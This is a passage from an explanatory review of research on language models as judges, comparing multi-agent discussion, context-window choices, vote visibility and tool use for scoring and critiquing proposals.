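RMSE makes the strict role look worse than it is for ranking proposals. The strict judge alone put the essays in almost the same order as the neutral judge (rank correlation 0.499 against 0.504) but scored them all lower, which a foundation could correct. The lenient judge alone had a lower RMSE than the neutral judge on both tasks (0.582 and 0.498), but also a lower rank correlation (0.478 and 0.417). The neutral judges were already too harsh, so almost anything that raised their scores would have reduced their error.

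By contrast, discussion did make the ranking worse. The researchers blame the unequal roles more than the interaction, an explanation that fits the RMSE figures better than the essay rankings. On the essays, the rank correlation fell by 0.053 when two neutral judges discussed and by 0.080 when the strict and lenient judges did, so about two-thirds of the loss occurred even without those roles. On the summaries, the neutral pair's correlation fell by only 0.011.

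Hiding the scores tested whether anchoring, the tendency to drift toward a number one has just seen, was the problem. Judges who saw only the reasons did worse on both tasks, and the average gap between their final essay scores grew from 0.18 to 0.39 points. This suggests that anchoring wasn't the problem, and seeing the scores seems to have helped the two judges coordinate.

The effect of discussion varied widely between models. On the essays, discussion between the strict and lenient judges left Gemma 3 27B's error almost unchanged (0.526, against 0.528 for the single judge), but GPT-4o-mini's rank correlation dropped from 0.516 to 0.315. With Qwen3.5 27B, two neutral judges had a lower error than one on both tasks. Neutral discussion raised the average error on the essays by 0.09, but the increase would be only 0.03 without Gemma 3 12B, whose error rose from 0.643 to 1.035.

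The researchers tried putting the two roles on different models, but none of the four pairings had a lower error than the best single judge in the comparison, Gemma 3 27B. The highest error, 1.143 on the essays, came from pairing a strict Qwen3.5 9B with a lenient Gemma 3 27B. Swapping their roles reduced the error to 0.746.

All six models are small or old by current standards, so leading models may handle the roles better. The judges ran at temperature zero and the researchers reported no reruns, so the results do not show whether discussion affects how repeatable the scores are.

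### Does discussion make known biases worse?

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether discussion protects a judge from four biases: favouring an answer because of its position, favouring longer answers, following the majority, and changing the verdict after being asked to reason first. They changed something that should not matter, such as the order of the answers, and counted how often the verdict stayed the same.

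In the debate set-up, a judge compared two answers and a critic then challenged the verdict. The judge could change its verdict after each of three rounds. The baseline was the same judge before any debate.

Most of the increase in bias came in the first round of debate. When DeepSeek-V3 filled both roles, swapping the order of the answers changed 17.9% of verdicts before the debate and 28.5% after one round. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, the figure rose from 20.7% to 33.3%. Further rounds did not significantly lower these rates, and the other biases followed the same pattern.

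A coordinator model that read several judges' independent verdicts fared much better, usually staying within about two percentage points of a single judge. With GPT-4o-mini as coordinator and four models as judges, swapping the answers changed 18.1% of verdicts on the same test set, slightly fewer than for GPT-4o-mini alone.

These figures may overstate the increase in bias, because they include ordinary random variation between reruns. Debates may vary more because they produce much more text, but that would still make their verdicts less consistent. The instructions also encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which may have changed correct verdicts as well as wrong ones.

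The choice of critic made a difference. Ma and colleagues also paired GPT-4o-mini with a critic whose model they had modified so that the order of the answers couldn't affect it. After three rounds, swapping the answers changed only 16.9% of verdicts. Llama 3.3 improved slightly with the same critic on this test set, but on a second set it remained worse than before the debate. Discussion can therefore reduce order bias as well as spread it, though not reliably.

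### Creative writing and forecasting

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, tested LLM judges on a very subjective task. Five people rated 200 short literary texts in Persian for originality, emotion, attractiveness and three other qualities. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then scored the same texts as plain single judges. On the texts by human writers, the models' average rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.396 for originality but only 0.073 for attractiveness.

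That left plenty of room for improvement, but neither majority voting among several models nor debate consistently improved agreement. Debate therefore had no clear advantage over voting, which requires no exchange of messages. One possible reason is that the models had little useful information to exchange about what Persian readers find attractive.

Forecasting gives a firmer test because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (December 2025) compared models' forecasts before and after they read one another's. It measured accuracy by log loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. If an event happens, a 90% forecast has a loss of 0.11 and a 60% forecast has a loss of 0.51.

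Deliberation reduced log loss by about 4% in one condition with different models, but had no effect in groups made up of copies of one model. The reduction is modest, like raising the probability assigned to the right outcome from 60.7% to 61.9% if the log loss started at 0.50. The difference between the groups makes sense, because a copy of the same model is less likely to have information that the others lack.

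### Why the studies disagree

The type of task can't fully explain the different results. Kumar's team and *Beyond Consensus* both used SummEval, but discussion improved the rank correlation with human scores for Kumar's team and lowered it in *Beyond Consensus*.

Some of the difference comes from the baseline. The largest gains appear when many calls are compared with one. Compared with several critics who score separately, discussion gained GPT-4 only a couple of questions out of 80 in the 2023 experiment, and it had no clear advantage over voting on the Persian texts.

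**Role design** probably explains more. The studies largely agree about critics with identical instructions. Two such critics did no better than a single judge in the 2023 experiment, and in the 2026 one they did about as well as a single judge on the summaries and worse on the essays. The studies disagree about critics with different roles. A critic assigned particular concerns, such as those of a teacher or a clinician, may raise something the others have missed. Assigning a critic a level of harshness adds no information about the work and mostly moves the scores up or down.

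Who makes the final decision also matters. In the courtroom design, the attacker and the defender argue, but neither one's score counts. In the strict and lenient pair, both scores count equally, so the judge that changes its score less during discussion pulls the average towards its own view. The foundation could therefore ask the engineer to look for technical flaws, but shouldn't ask it to be strict in general.

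It is harder to judge how the **model** affects the gain from discussion. In the 2023 experiment, discussion helped GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5, which might suggest that better models benefit less. But the courtroom method improved GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o by about the same amount on the summaries. Most of these experiments used models that are now well behind the best, so the size of the gain today is uncertain.

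On this evidence, discussion is not a safe default for scoring. Averaging the critics' separate scores takes less compute and avoids the risk that one critic dominates the discussion. Discussion is more likely to help when the critics know different things and can check one another's claims against the proposal.

### Why agreement reached by talking is weak evidence

Suppose that each of two critics is right 70% of the time about whether the sensors' batteries will last six months. If they answer independently, both are right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore:

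0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84

The more one critic conforms to the other, the less evidence their agreement gives the foundation that they are right. If the second critic always adopts the first one's answer, they agree every time but are right only 70% of the time, the same as one critic alone. If the second critic copies the answer half the time and otherwise decides independently, they agree in 79% of cases and are right in 75% of those.

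Language models show signs of conformity. When Ma's team added a statement that most people preferred one of the answers, single judges changed 22% to 27% of their verdicts on one test set, though some of those changes were ordinary variation between runs. Another critic's report is harder to dismiss than such a statement because it includes reasons, and a model can write persuasive reasons for a wrong score.

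On the Korean essays, judges could agree closely and still score inaccurately. After discussion, the strict and lenient judges on Qwen3.5 27B differed by an average of only 0.002 points, but their error was the largest of the six models. Their average score had fallen from 2.76 to 2.32, further from the human average of 3.49. The judges on Gemma 3 4B were still 0.56 points apart after discussion, but their error was less than half as large (0.600 against 1.281), partly because neither judge had moved the other's scores away from the human average.

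Disagreement can also grow while the scores improve. In the experiment with personas from research papers, agreement between the personas (Krippendorff's alpha) rose during the debate in all 11 groups on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fell in eight of the nine groups on Qwen3-235B. The average correlation with human ratings rose for both models. A foundation that judged its debates by agreement would therefore have missed the improvement on Qwen3-235B.

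A critic should still change its score in some cases. If the engineer quotes the page of the proposal that gives the battery life as two weeks, the chemist can check the quotation and has a good reason to drop from 4 to 3. But if the engineer just repeats that the project looks weak, the chemist has learned nothing new about the sensors. The foundation could test whether its critics respond to checkable evidence or to repeated opinions by adding a false objection to the discussion, such as a made-up battery life, and counting how many critics lower their scores without checking it.

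## How much of the conversation should each critic see?

A critic can respond to another critic's report only if that report is in its context. The same is true of its own earlier reports, because a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anyone who sets up a discussion therefore has to choose how much of the message history to include in each critic's prompt.

### How the history builds up

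In the AutoGen group chat that Wu and colleagues describe, every agent sees every message, so the history grows with each turn. Suppose an ecologist joins the chemist, the engineer and the accountant, and speaks last in each of three rounds. The chemist, who speaks first, gives its first score after reading only the proposal. The ecologist has also read three messages before its first score and eleven before its last.

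In AutoGen, a model chooses the next speaker, so a rerun may put the critics in a different order. Each critic will then have read different reports before scoring, which could also change the result. Fixing the speaking order avoids this.

Microsoft's newer Agent Framework gives each agent its own session but copies the full conversation into it before every turn. The documentation recommends group chat for work that agents refine together and the "concurrent" pattern for agents that should work independently. The concurrent pattern suits the critics' first scores, which should be independent.

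Programs can also shorten the history. Microsoft's AutoGen reference page *autogen_core.model_context* lists settings for keeping all messages, only the last few, or the first few and the last few. A Microsoft blog post adds the option of summarising older messages. A panel can withhold every message until all the critics have scored alone. The last column of the table gives the total input for the example that follows.

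| What each critic gets besides the proposal | What it keeps | What it loses | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every argument and score | Independence, for everyone after the first speaker | 135,600 |
| Last three messages | The newest arguments | Older objections and the critic's own last report | 114,000 |
| A 300-token summary, updated after each message | The main points so far | Exact wording, and anything the summariser leaves out | 108,900 |
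| Nothing in round one, then the latest report from every critic | Independent first scores and the critic's own position | Earlier versions of the reports | 115,200 |

### What a short window saves

Say the proposal is 8,000 tokens long and each message is 600. Four critics speaking three times each makes 12 turns, and every turn needs the whole proposal, which comes to 96,000 tokens. With full history, the first speaker reads no messages, the second reads one and the twelfth reads eleven, or 66 in all:

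96,000 + 66 × 600 = 135,600

With a window of three messages, the first three speakers read none, one and two, and the other nine read three each, or 30 in all:

96,000 + 30 × 600 = 114,000

The window saves only 16%, because the proposal makes up most of the input.

Even that saving can disappear when the server reuses its earlier computations. With full history, each prompt can repeat the previous one and add a single message, as long as the role instructions come last. The server then processes only 14,600 new tokens over the whole discussion. A short moving window drops its oldest message at each turn, so the server must reprocess the remaining messages, which raises the total to 24,200. If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the full history costs the same as 26,700 full-price tokens, and the short window the same as 33,180.

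### When a short window looks like randomness

With four critics in a fixed order, a critic's own last report is four messages back. A window of three messages therefore shows each critic the other three reports but not its own.

Suppose the engineer gives feasibility a 2 in the first round because of the battery. On its next turn, it sees reports from the accountant, the ecologist and the chemist, but not its own first report. If the other three all give a 4 and none mentions the battery, the engineer may also give a 4 without explaining the change. This contradiction comes from the missing report, so lowering the temperature wouldn't help, though someone reading the transcript might blame the model's randomness.

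The foundation can tell the two causes apart by rerunning the engineer's second turn several times with the same window, then several times with the engineer's first report added to it. Variation in scores within each set suggests randomness, while scores that are steady within each set but differ between the two suggest that the window is the cause.

Widening the window from three messages to four would include the critic's own last report and add 4,800 tokens. Having all four critics write at the same time and then exchange their latest reports would add only 1,200, and it would also produce four independent first scores. In a 2023 debate experiment, Chan's team found little difference in accuracy between taking turns and writing simultaneously, so the foundation would probably lose little or no accuracy by switching.

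A window can also drop the proposal if the program posted it as the first message instead of repeating it in every prompt. Keeping the first few messages as well as the last few prevents this.

### MARG and the papers that did not fit

Early systems had a stronger reason to limit how much text each agent saw. *MARG* (D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues, 2024) generated feedback on scientific papers with a version of GPT-4 that accepted about 8,000 tokens, fewer than many papers contain. It split each paper into chunks and gave each chunk to a "worker" agent. A leader agent, which had none of the paper's text, sent questions to the workers and combined their replies. Three such groups, each with an extra "expert" agent, covered experiments, clarity and impact.

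The messages took up space too. Each worker kept its initial prompts and only the three most recent messages. The leader kept everything it had sent but dropped older replies, since its own messages usually repeated the important parts of those replies.

Nine researchers judged 3.7 of MARG's comments per paper to be good, compared with 1.7 from a single agent with a one-line prompt and 0.3 from an earlier GPT-4 method that cut off long papers. They judged 8.1 of MARG's comments per paper to be bad, and six of the nine found its reviews "way too long". With so few raters, the lead over the single agent could be due to chance (p = 0.09). *Large Language Models for Automatic Peer Review and Revision in Scientific Documents* (D'Arcy, 2023) gives somewhat different figures for the same system, with 4.2 good comments against 1.5 for the best baseline.

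Both baselines were single judges, not panels simulated in one prompt, and the study rated comments rather than scores. Splitting the paper among agents doesn't seem to have caused the improvement. In an automatic test, D'Arcy and colleagues gave a leader and workers almost the same task instructions as a single agent that read the chunks one by one. The team's comments covered 8.5% of the points human reviewers raised, compared with 10.6% for the single agent. Coverage reached 15.8% only with the specialised groups, which used 1.24 million input tokens per paper, about 22 times as many as that single agent.

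Information also got lost between agents. In 53% of the 30 conversations the researchers examined, the leader failed to pass on something another agent needed. Often it had written a summary of the paper before the "send" command, so the other agents received only the text after the command. *TreeReview* (2025), which used *MARG* as a baseline, changed the rules so that each agent could send only one message per output, and only after it had finished planning.

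### Longer context windows

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions that models can now have context lengths of millions of tokens, but adds that processing very long inputs is still expensive. An 8,000-token proposal fits easily, so the foundation doesn't need to split it.

Splitting information among agents can also make them perform worse. Liu's team divided the data for algorithmic problems, such as sorting a list, among several agents. With one open model, even teams of two succeeded 15% to 49% less often than a single agent with all the data. The agents often exchanged enough information but failed to combine it correctly.

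*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with decisions based on contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. Across eight models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the necessary facts were spread across a team than when one model had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the team had to find those facts in longer source texts.

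The comparison somewhat favours the single model, because the researchers kept only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once when given all the facts. The single model also never had to search the source texts. Neither study involved scoring, but both suggest giving every critic the whole proposal and limiting only the messages it sees.

### Does a longer history change the verdict?

If the full conversation fits, the main reason to limit how much critics see is that the history influences them. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) measured this influence in twelve models, each acting as a plain single judge. The models gave yes-or-no verdicts on computer code, online comments and meals. They judged some items in a fresh conversation and others after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts on different items, where either 90% of the verdicts were "yes" or 90% were "no".

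The earlier verdicts shifted the next one in their direction by about five percentage points on average. The shift was roughly twice as large on items where the model's verdict already varied between runs, and a series of "no" answers had more effect than a series of "yes" answers. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty, so shortening the history from fifty messages to five would not have helped.

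The size of the effect is uncertain because about 7% of the answers were unreadable, and the least favourable assumption about them would reduce the effect almost to zero. Even so, the foundation should start a new conversation for each proposal, as Temkit recommends. Otherwise a run of weak proposals could lower the score of the next one, and the results would then depend on the order of the proposals. The experiment doesn't show how strongly a critic responds to other critics' reports on the same proposal.

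Evidence on summaries comes from ordinary chat. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real conversations and replaced each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary. GPT-5 often judged the next answer to be as good as the one produced with the full history, or better. Keeping only the last exchange often worked as well, but deleting the whole history made answers much worse. Full histories sometimes carried mistakes forward. For example, when a user asked for a different method of plotting data, the model kept a setting from the old method, which caused a bug.

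These results may not carry over to a panel. More than a third of the users' messages in the chats made sense without any history, whereas critics' messages all concern the same proposal. A one-sentence summary might also reduce the engineer's report to "worried about battery life" and omit the page number the chemist would need to check it.

Selecting relevant passages keeps their exact wording. In *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026), giving a model only the 5% of a conversation most relevant to a question worked about as well as giving it the full history. That test used 180 multiple-choice questions about simulated users' preferences, with one run per condition. A scoring program could show a critic only the messages about feasibility when the critic reconsiders its feasibility score.

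### What happens when critics see the votes

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, tested how seeing one another's votes affects models answering difficult science questions. Four models from different companies proposed answers and voted until they had all voted on the same set of answers. By default, no model could see the others' votes before casting its own. In a second condition, each could see the votes so far and the reasons for them.

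The answer that received the first vote won 54.1% of the time when votes were hidden and 67.8% when they were visible. When GPT-5's answer got the first vote, it won 40% of the time with hidden votes and 80% with visible ones. Some models cited the existing majority as a reason for their vote. The researchers call this herding and conclude that it speeds up agreement but sometimes makes the group settle too early.

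Herding can make a panel less consistent as well as less accurate. The models in this experiment acted without waiting for one another, so a different model could vote first on each run. If later voters follow that vote, a difference of a few seconds in response time could change the final answer. The study did not test this, and its models answered questions rather than assigning scores.

Showing the voters which model had written each answer raised GPT-5's rate of voting for its own answer from 81.0% to 88.4%, and ties rose from 14.1% of questions to 23.2%.

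The simplest protection for the foundation is to collect every critic's first score before showing the critics any scores. This requires no extra model calls and leaves independent scores to average if the discussion goes badly. Hiding the scores throughout the discussion, however, increased the error in *Beyond Consensus*.

### Long discussions can drift

In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) had three simulated experts discuss problems for seven turns and checked the group's answer after each one. They call a drop in answer quality from one turn to the next "problem drift". None of the ten tasks involved scoring, and both models they used are now old.

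The experts first agreed within two turns in 99% of cases. The effect of further discussion depended on the task. In translation, 69.9% of the answers were worse after the seventh turn than after the first, and 13.2% were better. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, 8.7% got worse and 4.0% got better. The translation figure probably overstates the damage, because the measure compares an answer with a reference text and can count harmless rewording as a decline. Scoring a proposal from 1 to 5 allows few possible answers, like a multiple-choice question, but it is subjective, like translation, so it isn't clear which figure is the better guide.

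Eight people examined 170 of the discussions that had drifted. The most common problem was a lack of progress (35%), with agents repeating one another or returning to the same points. Low-quality feedback appeared in 26%. Once the agents had agreed, they tended to keep proposing small changes that made the answer worse.

Becker and colleagues found that agents drifted even though each saw only the previous turn and the last answer the group had voted for. The researchers did not test a longer history, which might have reminded the agents of points they had already settled or given them more to repeat.

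The researchers also asked a model to detect drift as it happened, but only 15% of its alarms were correct. A fixed limit on rounds of revision is easier to apply. The foundation could allow one round after the independent first scores, and add another only if a critic has raised a new fact that the others can check in the proposal.

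## Does giving critics tools make their scores steadier?

Before scoring, a critic can check a quotation by rereading the proposal, and tools let it also check claims that require a calculation, an attached file or an outside source. Tools usually make its verdicts more accurate, but whether they make its scores more repeatable depends on what it checks and whether it runs the same checks every time.

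### How a critic uses a tool

A language model only produces text, so it can't open a file or run a program by itself. In a **tool call**, the model writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its inputs. The software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model then calls another tool or gives its score.

Suppose the river-sensor proposal promises six months of battery life. The engineer might check the promise like this:

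1. It opens the technical appendix with a file reader and finds a battery capacity of 2,400 milliamp-hours.
2. It searches the web for the sensor's data sheet, which gives an average current of 7 milliamps.
3. It runs one line of code, 2400 ÷ 7 ÷ 24, and gets 14.3 days.
4. It gives feasibility a 2 and includes the calculation in its report.

In one case from *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a judge had to decide whether the film *The Beekeeper* opened in China and the United States on the same day in 2024. The judge opened three web pages cited in the answer, found a release date of 12 January for both countries and accepted the claim.

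*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) classifies 34 judges that use tools, most commonly to run code or search. Some follow fixed rules about which tool to use, while others choose each step after seeing the previous result. Judges that choose as they go can follow up a surprising result, but two runs are more likely to diverge.

### Why a tool can steady a score or unsettle it

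Say the engineer gives feasibility a 2 if it discovers the battery problem and a 4 if it doesn't. If it discovers the problem on a share p of its runs, the variance of its score is:

(4 − 2)² × p × (1 − p)

| How the engineer works | Runs that find the problem | Variance of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Has no tools and always trusts the promise | 0% | 0 |
| Has no tools and guesses | 60% | 0.96 |
| Has tools but checks the battery on only half its runs | 50% | 1.00 |
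| Has tools and must check the battery | 98% | 0.08 |

Requiring a check makes the engineer that guesses far more consistent. The engineer that always trusted the promise was already perfectly consistent, but it was wrong every time. If it gets tools but uses them on only half its runs, it becomes more accurate and less consistent. The foundation can avoid most of this variation by listing the claims that every run must check.

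Judging novelty is more subjective. A search may find an earlier project with similar sensors on one run and miss it on the next. Even when both runs find it, the critic may call a cheaper version new on one run and a copy on the other. Reusing saved search results would remove the first kind of variation but not the second, because no tool can determine how different a project must be to count as new.

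Factual checks can leave room for interpretation too. In another case from *AJ-Bench*, an AI agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder. The judge compared the files, confirmed seven duplicate pairs and saw that one copy from each pair was still in its original place. It considered whether "all" meant both copies, then accepted the agent's more lenient reading, which was wrong according to the task's official check. A rerun could find the same files and choose the stricter reading.

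Long checks also give a critic more chances to diverge between runs. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) notes that randomness compounds over several steps and tools. If each of five choices has a 95% chance of matching the previous run's, two runs follow the same path only 77% of the time, though different paths may still lead to the same score. The paper measures how much each item's score varies between runs and how often reruns give the same pass-or-fail decision, rather than using ICC.

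### Searches that change between runs

A saved file has the same contents on every run, but a web search may return different pages. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citations by models that search the web, notes that the sources found for a query depend on the state of the search index at the time. According to *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), two runs of one agent on the same question may retrieve different extracts and need different numbers of searches, even when both succeed.

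The agent's own choices vary as well. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), a research agent retrieved different papers on independent runs, which may have contributed to its varied research plans. *RE-Searcher* (2025) ran search agents twice on the same questions. The GPT-4o agent seldom got a question right on only one of the two runs. The agent using Qwen2.5, a model with no prior training in using tools, was right on only one run about as often as it was right on both, or more often. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 are now old models, and none of these agents was a judge.

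*When Search Agents Should Ask* recommends saving the raw search results so others can replay them. The foundation could search once per proposal and give every critic the same saved pages. Rerunning the critics on those pages would measure the variation in their judgments, and rerunning everything with fresh searches would also capture the variation from searching. But a misleading saved page would affect every critic on every run, and the panel would still look consistent.

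### The same judge with and without tools

*AJ-Bench* contains the most direct test. Its 516 records show AI agents attempting 155 tasks involving web research, files and databases, or office documents. A plain single judge decided whether each attempt, or each item in a research answer, was correct. In one condition the judge only read the record, and in the other the same model could also search the web or inspect the files and documents the agent left behind.

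The measure was F1, which combines the share of the judge's "success" verdicts that were right with the share of real successes the judge found. The table shows the average F1 over three runs and the spread between runs.

| Model | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.00 ± 0.91 | 72.41 ± 1.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.49 ± 0.50 | 77.34 ± 1.36 |

Tools raised F1 by about 13 points with both models, but scores also varied more between runs. Three runs are too few to be sure this increase in variation is real. If tools had no effect on variation and the results were normally distributed, increases at least this large would occur 23% of the time for GPT-5 mini and 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Shi and colleagues also give 95% intervals for seven types of task for each model. The intervals were narrower with tools in eight of the 14 comparisons and wider in six.

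These figures are for overall F1, where changes to individual verdicts can cancel out. The benchmark also leaves out tasks whose answers change quickly, such as looking up shopping prices, and documents that don't look the same each time. The scores of a judge that checks live prices in a grant budget could vary more.

Tools did not always help. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on file tasks fell from 69.76 without tools to 62.72 with them. Results also depended on the software that manages the tool calls. GPT-5 mini scored 60.84 on broad web searches without tools, but 51.13 with a framework that made it write out its reasoning before each action.

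Most of DeepSeek-V3.2's errors came after it received a tool's result. Depending on the type of task, it misread the result in 40% to 67% of its errors and reasoned wrongly from correct evidence in another 11% to 54%. In one case, a judge confirmed that a required file did not exist, but the recorded verdict was still a pass.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, added tools to existing single-model judges that chose the better of two answers. A model first selected the relevant tools. The fact-checking tool split an answer into separate claims and searched the web for each, while two others ran code to check programs and mathematics. A final model call used the results to choose an answer. If no tool seemed useful, the system kept the original judge's verdict.

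The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the correct answer with a simple or a detailed judging prompt.

| Task and prompt | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH mathematics problems, simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH mathematics problems, detailed prompt | 88% | 93% |

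On the factual answers, the detailed prompt alone gave most of the improvement that tools gave. On another set of mathematics problems, the judge with the detailed prompt and no tools beat every version with tools. Tools helped most on hard programming problems, where the plain judges did worse than chance because they preferred incorrect solutions written by GPT-4. Executing the code largely corrected that preference, which averaging more runs would not have done.

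Tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points on simple programming, where GPT-4-class judges were already right more than 97% of the time. Findeis and colleagues suggest that running code may have added noise. Their program also chooses at random between the tools and the plain judge when a tool seems useful for only one of the two answers, so the same comparison may get a fact check on one run and not on the next.

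GPT-4o's accuracy did not noticeably improve when the researchers gave it a code tool and web search without the surrounding steps. With the detailed prompt, it also gave more answers that the program could not read. The researchers repeated most tests five times, but they analyzed average accuracy, not how often individual verdicts changed.

### When an agent writes the evaluation

Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, tested systems that write programs to evaluate AI agents, rather than scoring the agents directly. The systems read an agent's code, usually with records of its work. For the foundation, this would be like asking a model to write the rubric and the scoring software.

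The simplest system made a single call without tools. A one-stage agent could read files, run code and search the web, with up to 50 tool calls. A two-stage agent had the same tools but wrote a plan first. The researchers' own system, EvalAgent, added instructions, reusable code and a tool that looks up current software documentation.

The table shows how many of 40 evaluations ran at the first attempt and gave meaningful results.

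| System | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single call, no tools | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| One-stage agent with tools | 17.5% | 35.0% |
| Two-stage agent with tools | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| EvalAgent | 62.5% | 65.0% |

With Sonnet, the one-stage agent succeeded twice as often as the single call but used about 34 times as many tokens. The agent could also test and revise its work, so the gain may not come from the tools alone. With Haiku, the agent succeeded on only one more evaluation than the single call.

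In a cleaner test, which removed only the documentation tool from EvalAgent, Sonnet's success rate fell from 65.0% to 20.0% and Haiku's from 62.5% to 47.5%. The tool supplied details that have one right answer at any given time, such as the format for a model's name.

These figures measure the quality of the evaluations. The study measured consistency only for a separate grader, Claude Opus 4.5, which opened the files and compared EvalAgent's work with the other systems' work. All three runs of the grader agreed in 76.3% of cases, and pairs of runs agreed in 84.2%. The grader had tools on every run, so these agreement rates can't show whether tools made it steadier.

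The three runs agreed more often on code quality (84.6%) than on which system better met the user's request (75.0%). Zhou and colleagues think this is because code offers more concrete evidence. That explanation would fit the difference between checking a battery and judging novelty.

The 76.3% is less impressive than it looks because the grader preferred EvalAgent in about nine out of ten comparisons. A grader that picked EvalAgent at random 90% of the time would give three matching verdicts in about 73% of cases (0.9³ + 0.1³). The researchers also compare the 76.3% with a chance level of 33.3%, which is how often two runs would agree if they chose at random between a win, a loss and a tie. Three such runs would all agree only 11% of the time.

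### When a comparison measures tools and not agents

*Agent-as-a-Judge*, published by Zhuge and colleagues in 2024, popularized the idea of a judge that investigates before it decides. According to Yu, their judge evaluated AI programming agents on 55 development tasks and could check intermediate steps, such as whether the code compiled. In one comparison, it disagreed with the majority of human judges on 0.3% of decisions, while a plain single judge disagreed on 31%.

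The plain judge saw only the final outputs, so the comparison shows the value of more evidence and checking. Because a single agent did the judging, the comparison doesn't test whether adding judges helps.

The same confusion can arise with a panel. Suppose the foundation gives its separate critics web search and a calculator, then compares them with a one-prompt panel that has neither. If the critics are better at spotting the battery problem, the calculator may be the only reason. The foundation would need to vary the tools and the number of agents separately to find out.

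You et al. compared five agent-based judges with three models trained to reason about which answer is better, and found no uniform advantage for the agents. They add that published benchmarks don't isolate the effects of tools, planning or combining verdicts. The benchmarks also use fixed pairs of answers, which can often be judged without outside evidence.

Two of the judges ran on the same small model, Qwen3-8B. Multi-Agent Verification adds up approvals from several critics that each check one aspect, while VerifiAgent chooses a tool to check the reasoning. On one benchmark, VerifiAgent was more accurate on mathematics (80.0% against 67.8%) but less accurate on code (45.9% against 52.4%) and ordinary chat (41.3% against 62.6%). The two differ in more than their tools, but the results show that tools and multiple critics can be used separately.

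A one-prompt panel can also use tools. The model pauses its answer while the software runs the calculation, then continues as the next expert. None of these studies gave the same tools to a one-prompt panel and to separate critics. The two setups would probably use the tools differently, because every expert in a one-prompt panel would see the same search result, while separate critics might each search and find different pages.

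## Do several agents write more useful critiques than one model?

An evaluation needs written comments as well as scores. The river-sensor team can't tell from a feasibility score of 2 what to fix, and the foundation may have to explain why it turned them down.

A comment is **specific** if it applies only to the proposal under review, and **correct** if the proposal supports it. For example, "The batteries last two weeks and the budget has no money for replacements" is specific, while "The budget is too low" could appear in almost any review. **Coverage** is the share of the real problems that a review raises. A review is **useful** if its comments help someone improve the work or decide about it. Longer reviews tend to cover more but also contain more comments that are wrong or trivial.

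*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, includes instructions for an AI judge that checks each comment for correctness, significance and evidence. According to those instructions, experts often disagree on these points.

### Authors preferred the single report

The most direct test of usefulness is in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (2026). Havranek and Irsova asked the researchers who wrote 44 meta-analyses in economics (papers that pool the results of earlier studies) to rank three AI reports on their own paper by how useful they were for improving it.

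A frontier model, one of the most capable available, wrote one report in a single pass without simulating a panel. The other two reports came from multi-agent debate tools called mad-research and paper-workshop, which Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win.

The researchers registered their plan in advance and hid which system had written each report. All three reports used the same template and were about the same length, so no system could rank higher by writing more. Each author ranked all three reports on one paper, so differences between papers could not favour any system.

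The authors preferred the single pass. On average they ranked it 0.66 places above mad-research (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 above paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95), although paper-workshop used about thirty times as many tokens. The two tools were only 0.09 places apart, too little to say which was better.

These gaps are easier to picture as average ranks. If every author ranked all three reports without ties, the three average ranks add up to 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. With s as the average rank of the single pass:

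s + (s + 0.66) + (s + 0.57) = 6, so s = 1.59

The average ranks for mad-research and paper-workshop are then 2.25 and 2.16. A report's rank is one plus the number of reports above it, so the single pass had an average of 0.59 reports above it. It therefore won about 70% of its head-to-head comparisons with the two tools.

Fixing the length makes the comparison fair but narrower. A panel that finds twice as many problems has to leave half of them out, so the experiment tests how well each system uses limited space, not how many problems it can find. The experiment also measured perceived usefulness for finished papers. An author may dislike a correct comment that would take a year's work to address, while a foundation deciding on a grant would want to know about it. Havranek and Irsova limit their answer to meta-analyses in economics and treat whether AI should referee papers as a separate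 question.

### An AI judge reversed the result

Havranek and Irsova also checked how AI judges would have ranked the reports in place of the authors. Gemini would have ranked paper-workshop first among the three AI reports, whereas the authors preferred the single pass.

People often worry that AI judges favour text from their own model family, and *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) lists this among their biases. Using an outside model is a sensible precaution, but Gemini, the only judge whose family had written none of the reports, did not reach the same verdict as the authors.

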